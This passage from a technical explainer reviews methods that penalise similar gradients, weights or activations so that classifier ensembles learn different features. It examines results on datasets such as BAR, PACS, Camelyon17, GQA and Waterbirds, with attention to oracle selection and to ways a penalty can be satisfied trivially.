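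These tools could also measure whether a group of models needs the constraint. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) measures the cosine of the angle between a classifier's loss gradient and the tangent space, and finds that the gradients often point away from the manifold. It also notes that even random vectors have some component in the tangent space. For a k-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, the typical cosine for a random vector is √(k/D). For the collages, with 24 dimensions out of 256, this is about 0.31, so a value near 0.31 would not indicate alignment.

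A more accurate projection cannot supply information that the training data lack. If the training photographs show birds only against the sky, a diffusion model that reproduced them perfectly would do the same, and its manifold would have no direction that changes the bird without changing the sky.

An imperfect generator can be more useful for this purpose. Scimeca and colleagues found that early in training, their diffusion models produced images that contained many new combinations of features but did not look like the data. Later images were realistic and still included some new combinations. With further training, the images became nearly perfect and the new combinations disappeared.

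Researchers used 3,000 images from partly trained image generators to make networks disagree. At most 11% of the networks stopped relying mainly on colour in pictures of simple objects, compared with 16% with real images that combined features in new ways. On faces, up to 23% stopped relying mainly on ethnicity, compared with 38% with real images. Generated images could also serve as the unlabelled data for learning a manifold, but someone would have to decide when to stop training the generator.

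## Applying the penalty in a learned feature space

Restricting gradients to the data manifold removes directions in which images never vary, but properties such as shape and texture still share the same pixels. A trained image network may already represent these properties with separate internal features. If so, penalizing gradients with respect to those features, instead of the pixels, could distinguish between the properties.

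In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues apply the penalty in a learned feature space in all their experiments on natural images. Each model has a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of features h, and a small classifier, called a head, which turns h into a prediction. All the models share one extractor, so only the heads differ, and the penalty compares the gradients of the heads with respect to h. They chose this setup mainly to reduce computation, since a laptop can train dozens of small heads at once. Where the network is split determines what the penalty measures, though Teney and colleagues describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

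### From pixels to features

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x. It has one row for each feature, and that row is the feature's own input gradient. By the chain rule, a model with head g has the pixel gradient

∇ₓf = Jᵀ∇ₕg

so for two heads on the same extractor,

∇ₓf₁ · ∇ₓf₂ = (∇ₕg₁)ᵀ JJᵀ (∇ₕg₂)

The penalty in feature space leaves out the matrix JJᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the input gradients of features i and j. Orthogonality in h and orthogonality in x agree for every pair of heads only if JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the features' input gradients all have the same length and are orthogonal to one another.

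If we add independent noise of variance σ² to every pixel, the features change with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The penalty in feature space instead corresponds to adding independent noise of equal variance to each feature, even if no change to the image could produce the resulting combination of feature values.

Leaving out JJᵀ can help. In an earlier example, x₁ was shape plus sky and x₂ was sky alone, so the pure shape and sky models had a cosine of about −0.71 and the penalty pushed them away from the right answer. If an extractor has learned to output shape and sky separately, as h = (x₁ − x₂, x₂), the two heads have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) with respect to h, so the penalty is zero.

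But applying the penalty in feature space can also hide that two models are identical. Suppose the extractor outputs the same feature twice, h = (x₁, x₁), and one head outputs h₁ while the other outputs h₂. Their gradients with respect to h are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, yet both models output x₁ for every image. Both rows of the extractor's Jacobian J are (1, 0), so every entry of JJᵀ is 1, and the dot product of the pixel gradients is 1 instead of 0.

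### Scaling and mixing features

Whether two heads are orthogonal also depends on the scale of the features. Let h = (s, k), where s is the shape and k is the sky. The heads s + k and s − k have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If the extractor outputs 10k in place of k, the same two models have head gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. A typical network doesn't fix this scale. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a channel by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

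For their experiments on photographs and paintings, Teney and colleagues multiply each gradient by the features before comparing. The dot product becomes

Σᵢ hᵢ² · (∂g₁/∂hᵢ) · (∂g₂/∂hᵢ)

Multiplying a channel by 10 divides its derivatives by 10, so this sum stays the same. The sum also leaves out any channel that is zero for the image. Teney and colleagues found that the product worked clearly better than the plain gradient with ResNet features. This may be partly because the product does not depend on the scale of the channels.

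It does not help when the features are mixed. Suppose that a second extractor outputs (s, s + k) instead of (s, k). It carries the same information, and a linear head can compute exactly the same functions from it, but the gradients change:

| Model | Gradient on (s, k) | Gradient on (s, s + k) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sky, k | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blend, s + k | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

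The shape head is orthogonal to the sky head with the first extractor and to the blend with the second. Any two linear heads are orthogonal for some equally informative set of features, unless one head is a multiple of the other. One such set has the outputs of the two heads as its first two features. Orthogonality in feature space is therefore evidence about content only if the extractor's individual channels already correspond to separate concepts.

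Teney and colleagues prefer gradients to weights or activations because two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if they are built differently. Gradients with respect to h are likewise independent of how a head is built, but they depend on how the extractor is built.

With a linear head, g = w · h, the gradient with respect to the features h is the weight vector w at every image. Training therefore takes less compute, because the penalty no longer requires second derivatives. Linear heads that are orthogonal at one point in feature space are also orthogonal everywhere, which rules out the ripples that made two nearly identical models orthogonal at the training inputs. But two orthogonal heads can still give almost the same outputs, because the features of a trained network are usually substantially correlated.

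### Why the extractor stays frozen

As written, the training objective in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* adjusts the extractor along with the heads, but in the experiments on natural images, Teney and colleagues froze the extractor first. *Predicting is not Understanding* rules out training the extractor under the penalty because the extractor could copy one feature onto several channels, as in h = (x₁, x₁). If two heads both use x₁, training can bring the penalty to zero by copying x₁ onto a second channel and moving one head to the copy, with no loss of accuracy for either head. Learning a harder feature would also bring the penalty to zero, but it would require much more change to the extractor, and simplicity bias makes that less likely.

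Freezing the extractor prevents this but limits what the heads can learn. Since ∇ₓf = Jᵀ∇ₕg, each model's pixel gradient is a weighted sum of the features' input gradients. If no feature responds to some change in the image, no head can respond to it. For example, if the extractor gives the same h for a bird in the sky and a bird in the street, each head must give the same output for both.

Simplicity bias can affect the extractor too. An extractor trained on the biased data may have kept little of the harder feature. One trained on a broad collection of photographs is more likely to keep it, but then much of the diversity comes from that collection and not from the penalty. A frozen extractor may also contain near-copies of the same feature, so the heads can satisfy the penalty by using different copies.

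### Activities and visual styles

The activity photographs mentioned earlier come from the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR). The training photographs show six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. The test photographs show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues trained groups of 64 heads on frozen features from a ResNet-50. The table shows accuracy on the test photographs.

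| Training | Average model | Ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Penalty on the size of the scores | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The last column uses oracle selection. The other two don't involve model selection, but Teney and colleagues also used the test photographs to set the weight of every penalty. As noted earlier, shorter gradients alone could explain nearly all of the best model's gain. The ensemble result is more interesting because the orthogonality penalty beats the next best method by 0.9 percentage points. The ensemble's members probably make more varied mistakes. That wouldn't show that some of them use the person and others the place, but one could test this by putting the same climber in front of different backgrounds.

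PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Teney and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the three training styles, using accuracy on the test style to decide when to stop, then froze it. Averaged over the four styles, the best of 64 heads was 82.9% accurate without the penalty and 84.2% with it. The best-head figures use oracle selection, but a randomly chosen head also improved, from 82.0% to 82.9%. The best head gained 2.4 points on cartoons, 1.4 on paintings and 1.1 on sketches, but nothing on photographs, where it already scored 96.2%.

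As described earlier, the heads that did best on paintings also did better at detecting horses and people in VLCS, a separate collection of photographs, with an average AUC of 79.7% instead of 74.6%. VLCS played no part in selecting the heads, so this is the strongest evidence from these experiments that the penalty helped find something useful. But a high score on paintings did not always carry over to VLCS. Heads trained with both the orthogonality penalty and a penalty on the size of the scores reached 86.1% on paintings, above the 85.7% of ordinary heads, but only 74.5% on VLCS.

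The gain on VLCS suggests that the selected heads rely on more widely useful features, but it does not show which features these are. Teney and colleagues also plot the heads' gradients in two dimensions, where the penalty spreads them out. Treating this spread as evidence of different features is nearly circular, because the plot places heads according to the dot product of their gradients, which the penalty reduces.

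### Tissue from new hospitals

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumours in images from a hospital not in the training data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues froze a DenseNet-121 already trained on this task and trained linear classifiers on its 1,024 features. Changing only the seed made almost no difference, and the classifiers had 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital. With the orthogonality penalty, the best of 12 classifiers reached 74.6%. Adding the on-manifold constraint, which here projects each weight vector onto the main components of the features, raised this to 81.6%.

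The penalty made some classifiers better than the ordinary one and others worse, and the figures above are for the one that did best on images from the test hospital. Choosing it that way is oracle selection, but it may be fairly realistic here. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on them correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest. A hospital that could label a few hundred of its own images could probably find a good classifier. Images from a third hospital would help less, because different classifiers did best there.

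The result shows that the frozen network had computed information useful for the new hospital that its ordinary classifier did not use. Whether each new classifier uses a different property of the tissue is less clear. Thirteen principal components capture 95% of the variance of the 1,024 features, which leaves about a thousand directions in which the features hardly vary. With the penalty alone, weight vectors can become orthogonal by differing in those directions, which probably explains why the constraint helped so much.

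When Teney and colleagues applied the constraint, they used as many components as classifiers. As with the maximal sets discussed earlier, if 12 weight vectors in 12 dimensions are exactly orthogonal, at least one must have an absolute cosine of about 0.29 or more with the direction that works best at the new hospital. Spreading the classifiers over the whole space could therefore improve the best one even if none matched a property that a pathologist would name.

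The size of the gain also depends heavily on the extractor. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of the DenseNet, trained from different seeds:

| Change in accuracy at the new hospital | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | −1.5 points | +2.6 points | +6.2 points |
| With on-manifold projection | +0.1 points | +6.0 points | +13.2 points |

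The main results come from the copy with the highest gains in both rows. Without any penalty, accuracy ranged from 60.2% to 78.5% across copies, so the choice of extractor mattered more than the penalty. The lowest-scoring copy reached only 63.7% with the full method, including fine-tuning, which is consistent with its features lacking the necessary information.

### Questions about images

GQA is a dataset of questions about photographs, such as whether a man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. Teney and colleagues trained small networks on its yes-or-no questions. An object detector had already described up to 36 objects in each photograph, using 2,048 features per object, and the networks received these features averaged over the objects. The penalty compared gradients with respect to the 2,048 averages.

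The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each group, again with oracle selection. The last column is the average rank correlation between models' saliency scores, which estimate how much each object contributed to the answer.

| Training | Models | Ordinary questions | Questions with rare answers | Saliency correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 67.9% | 66.5% | 0.68 |
| Penalty | 3 | 67.6% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
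| Penalty and on-manifold constraint | 3 | 68.7% | 72.5% | 0.59 |
| No penalty | 16 | 68.6% | 67.3% | |
| Penalty | 16 | 68.1% | 69.6% | |
| Penalty and on-manifold constraint | 16 | 69.3% | 71.5% | |

With three models, the penalty alone barely helps. Teney and colleagues suggest that it cannot find meaningful features in such a large space. With 16 models, it helps somewhat on questions with rare answers. The constraint helps more in both cases.

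The fall in saliency correlation is modest, and the penalty can be expected to cause part of it whether or not the models have learned different concepts. An object's score is the dot product of the model's gradient with the object's features. Across the objects in one photograph, the covariance between two models' scores is therefore (∇ₕg₁)ᵀC(∇ₕg₂), where C is the covariance matrix of the objects' features. The penalty reduces the same expression without C. The correlation also does not track accuracy, since it is slightly higher with the constraint than without it, although the constraint adds 5.4 points on the questions with rare answers.

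Teney and colleagues show photographs in which three models give the same answer while their saliency maps highlight different regions. They find this notable because the features are averaged over the whole image, so the penalty does not act directly on location. Editing a highlighted region and asking the question again would show whether the models depend on different parts of the image.

The effect was also absent when the experiment was repeated with all kinds of question. The saliency correlation was 0.14 for ordinary models and ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 in four groups trained with the penalty, two of which also had the constraint. Only one of the four was below 0.14. Accuracy on questions with rare answers fell slightly in all four groups, from 35.6% to between 33.8% and 35.2%.

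### The collages in feature space

Unlike these experiments on natural images, one that Teney and colleagues ran in feature space is an intervention test. They passed full-size collages through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary heads averaged 62.6% accuracy over the four tiles, which again means they used only the digit. A group trained with the penalty alone averaged 66.3%. Groups that also had the on-manifold constraint averaged 82.5% and 85.8%, and the upper bound was 95.1%.

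So the method can separate nameable features in a learned space, and better features raise the limit on what it can find. The upper bound for the vehicle tile was 89.9%, compared with 68.6% when the heads worked directly on shrunken images. But Teney and colleagues took the features from a middle layer that still has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, and each tile mostly keeps its own part of that grid. This is the same favourable case as before, where different content has different coordinates. The experiments on BAR, PACS and GQA used features averaged over the whole image, and nobody has run a similar test on those.

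### Orthogonal attention heads

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, apply the penalty within a single model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Several attention heads then combine information from the tokens in parallel. The method works in three steps:

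1. Calculate the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the tokens once for each attention head, counting only the effect that passes through that head.
2. At each token, take the squared cosine between the gradients of every pair of heads.
3. Average over the tokens, sum over the pairs, and add the result to the training loss.

The penalty calculates the cosine separately at each token, so a head that barely uses a patch counts as much there as one that relies on it. With whole-image gradients on the collages, two heads that use different parts of the image would satisfy the penalty automatically, but here they must use different channels of the same token.

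One test used the digit-and-vehicle pairs, but with the digit matching the vehicle in only 90% of the training images. The label was always the vehicle. On test images where the two no longer matched, Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Prediction from | Ordinary training | Orthogonality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 56.9% | 62.3% |
| The best single head | 64.4% | 70.1% |

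They chose the best head using labelled images from the shifted distribution, so the second row is an upper bound. They set the penalty's strength the same way. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 83.4% to 83.9%, which is within the variation between runs. With the best single head, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.0%.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using images in which digits and vehicles varied independently. They measured how well each head's prediction matched the digit and the vehicle. With ordinary training, many heads carried some information about both, but with the penalty, most heads predicted only one. This result comes close to meeting the definition of semantic difference by intervention, and it is some of the best evidence that orthogonal gradients in a learned space can separate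 named features.

The model trained its own tokens, so in principle it could have copied one feature onto several channels, but it evidently did not do this for all its heads. The mismatched 10% of the training images may have helped, because a model that used only the digit would misclassify them. The orthogonality penalty did not have this advantage on the original collages, where every tile predicted the label perfectly.

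### Orthogonal weights in whole networks

Yunis tested a related idea in networks that did not share a feature extractor. After training one network, he used a singular value decomposition to find the directions to which each layer's weights responded most strongly. He then trained the next network with its weights constrained to be orthogonal to these directions, and repeated the process. This method constrains weights rather than input gradients, but Yunis similarly hoped that a network would learn a new feature if it could not use the old directions.

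This worked on the digit-and-vehicle pairs. The first networks ignored the vehicle, as ordinary networks do, but in later rounds, swapping the vehicle for one of the other class made more than 60% of predictions wrong, so these networks relied on it. The networks did not learn to use the vehicle when Yunis flattened each layer's weights into one long vector instead of keeping them as a matrix. He attributes this to how easily such long vectors can be orthogonal.

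The method barely improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear classifier on each ensemble's combined features to recognise the 100 classes of a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 29.8% with networks that differed only in their random seeds and 30.4% with networks that had orthogonal weights. The networks' features were also about as similar in both ensembles. The orthogonal networks all began from the same starting weights, so the constraint may have produced only about as much variety as reseeding would.

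Yunis suggests two explanations. First, a vector can become orthogonal to another while keeping all its large entries, if many small entries change to cancel their contribution to the dot product. Second, a network can move the same features to different channels and undo the change in the next layer. This is similar to the copied feature in h = (x₁, x₁). A shared frozen extractor would prevent it only if the extractor's output contained no copied features.

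### Penalising similar representations

To avoid the second trick, Yunis penalised a similarity measure that does not depend on which channel carries which feature. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks relate the same set of inputs. For each network, one subtracts the average from every feature and then builds a table of the dot products between the features of every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables, then

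CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣᵢⱼKᵢⱼ² · ΣᵢⱼLᵢⱼ²)

A network with features (s, 0) and one with features (0, s) have identical tables, so their CKA is 1 even though they use different channels. A network that represents only the shape and one that represents only the sky have a CKA of 0 if all four combinations of shape and sky are equally common. But if shape and sky always match, as in the toy bird data, these two networks also have identical tables. A CKA penalty would then penalize them as much as two copies of one network, so it too depends on training data in which the features vary separately.

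On the photographs, the penalty raised the accuracy of the combined features from 29.8% to 35.7%. A single network four times as wide, with more parameters than the whole ensemble, reached 25.1%. The ensemble therefore learned features that carried more information about the new dataset. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the combined features cannot show how this information is divided among the networks, or whether any of it corresponds to a named concept.

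Yunis found no such gain in language modelling. He trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. Ensembles whose networks differed only in their seeds had a prediction loss of 7.68, compared with 7.69 for those trained with the CKA penalty (lower is better). Four variants of the penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. All these models predicted the articles very badly, so the test may not have detected small improvements in their features.

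Yunis used gradients to find out what had gone wrong. The penalty had made the language models' activations less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss were as similar as before. He concludes that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. A penalty on activations can therefore produce superficial differences, just as a penalty on gradients can. In the image networks, both the activations and the gradients became less similar.

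### Orthogonal heads on frozen features

Gillis and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, similarly found that orthogonal weights did not ensure different predictions among heads that share a frozen extractor. They wanted to recognise unfamiliar images with little computation, using the idea that an ensemble's members should disagree about such images. They trained 32 linear heads on the same features and penalised the squared cosine between the heads' weights. For linear heads, this is nearly the same as the orthogonality penalty on gradients, except that it treats each head's weights for all the classes as one long vector.

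The table compares heads trained under the penalty with heads that differ only in their starting weights. Weight diversity is one minus the average absolute cosine between heads. The AUC is the probability that the heads disagree more about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one.

| Extractor and its accuracy | Weight diversity | AUC, unfamiliar classes | AUC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
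| Small network, 82.1% | 0.04 → 0.98 | 0.646 → 0.656 | 0.697 → 0.685 |
| Wide ResNet, 93.5% | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.746 → 0.771 | 0.845 → 0.869 |

The weights became almost orthogonal with both extractors, but detection improved on both kinds of unfamiliar image only with the better one. Gillis and colleagues conclude that whether diversity improves detection depends on the quality of the features.

Two heads can also have orthogonal weights and make exactly the same predictions. Suppose a head has weights (1, 0) for "bird" and (−1, 0) for "other". Adding (0, 1) to both gives one new head, and subtracting (0, 1) from both gives another. Written as single vectors, the new heads are (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and their dot product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. But each change shifts both class scores equally, so both new heads give the same softmax probabilities as the original. It is unclear how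 much this happens in real training. However, with ten heads on the small network's features, the predictions of the orthogonal heads varied about 400 times less than those of ten separately trained networks.

The result was even clearer when each head had two layers and the penalty applied to the first. On MNIST digits, one minus the CKA between the heads' activations was 0.015 both with and without the penalty. Gillis and colleagues explain that the second layer can cancel the penalty's effect on the first.

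They therefore penalised correlations between the heads' activations over the training data. This replaces the artificial noise behind the gradient penalty with the variation in real images. On the digits, the diversity of the activations rose from 0.015 to 0.52, and the AUC for detecting unfamiliar digits rose from 0.888 to 0.944. On frozen features from a ResNet-18, the new penalty also gave a higher AUC than orthogonal weights (0.858 against 0.843) for detecting unfamiliar classes similar to the training data.

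More varied predictions were not always more useful. With ten heads on the small network's features, the new penalty made the predictions roughly 170 times as varied as orthogonal weights did, but the AUC for unfamiliar classes fell from 0.644 to 0.591.
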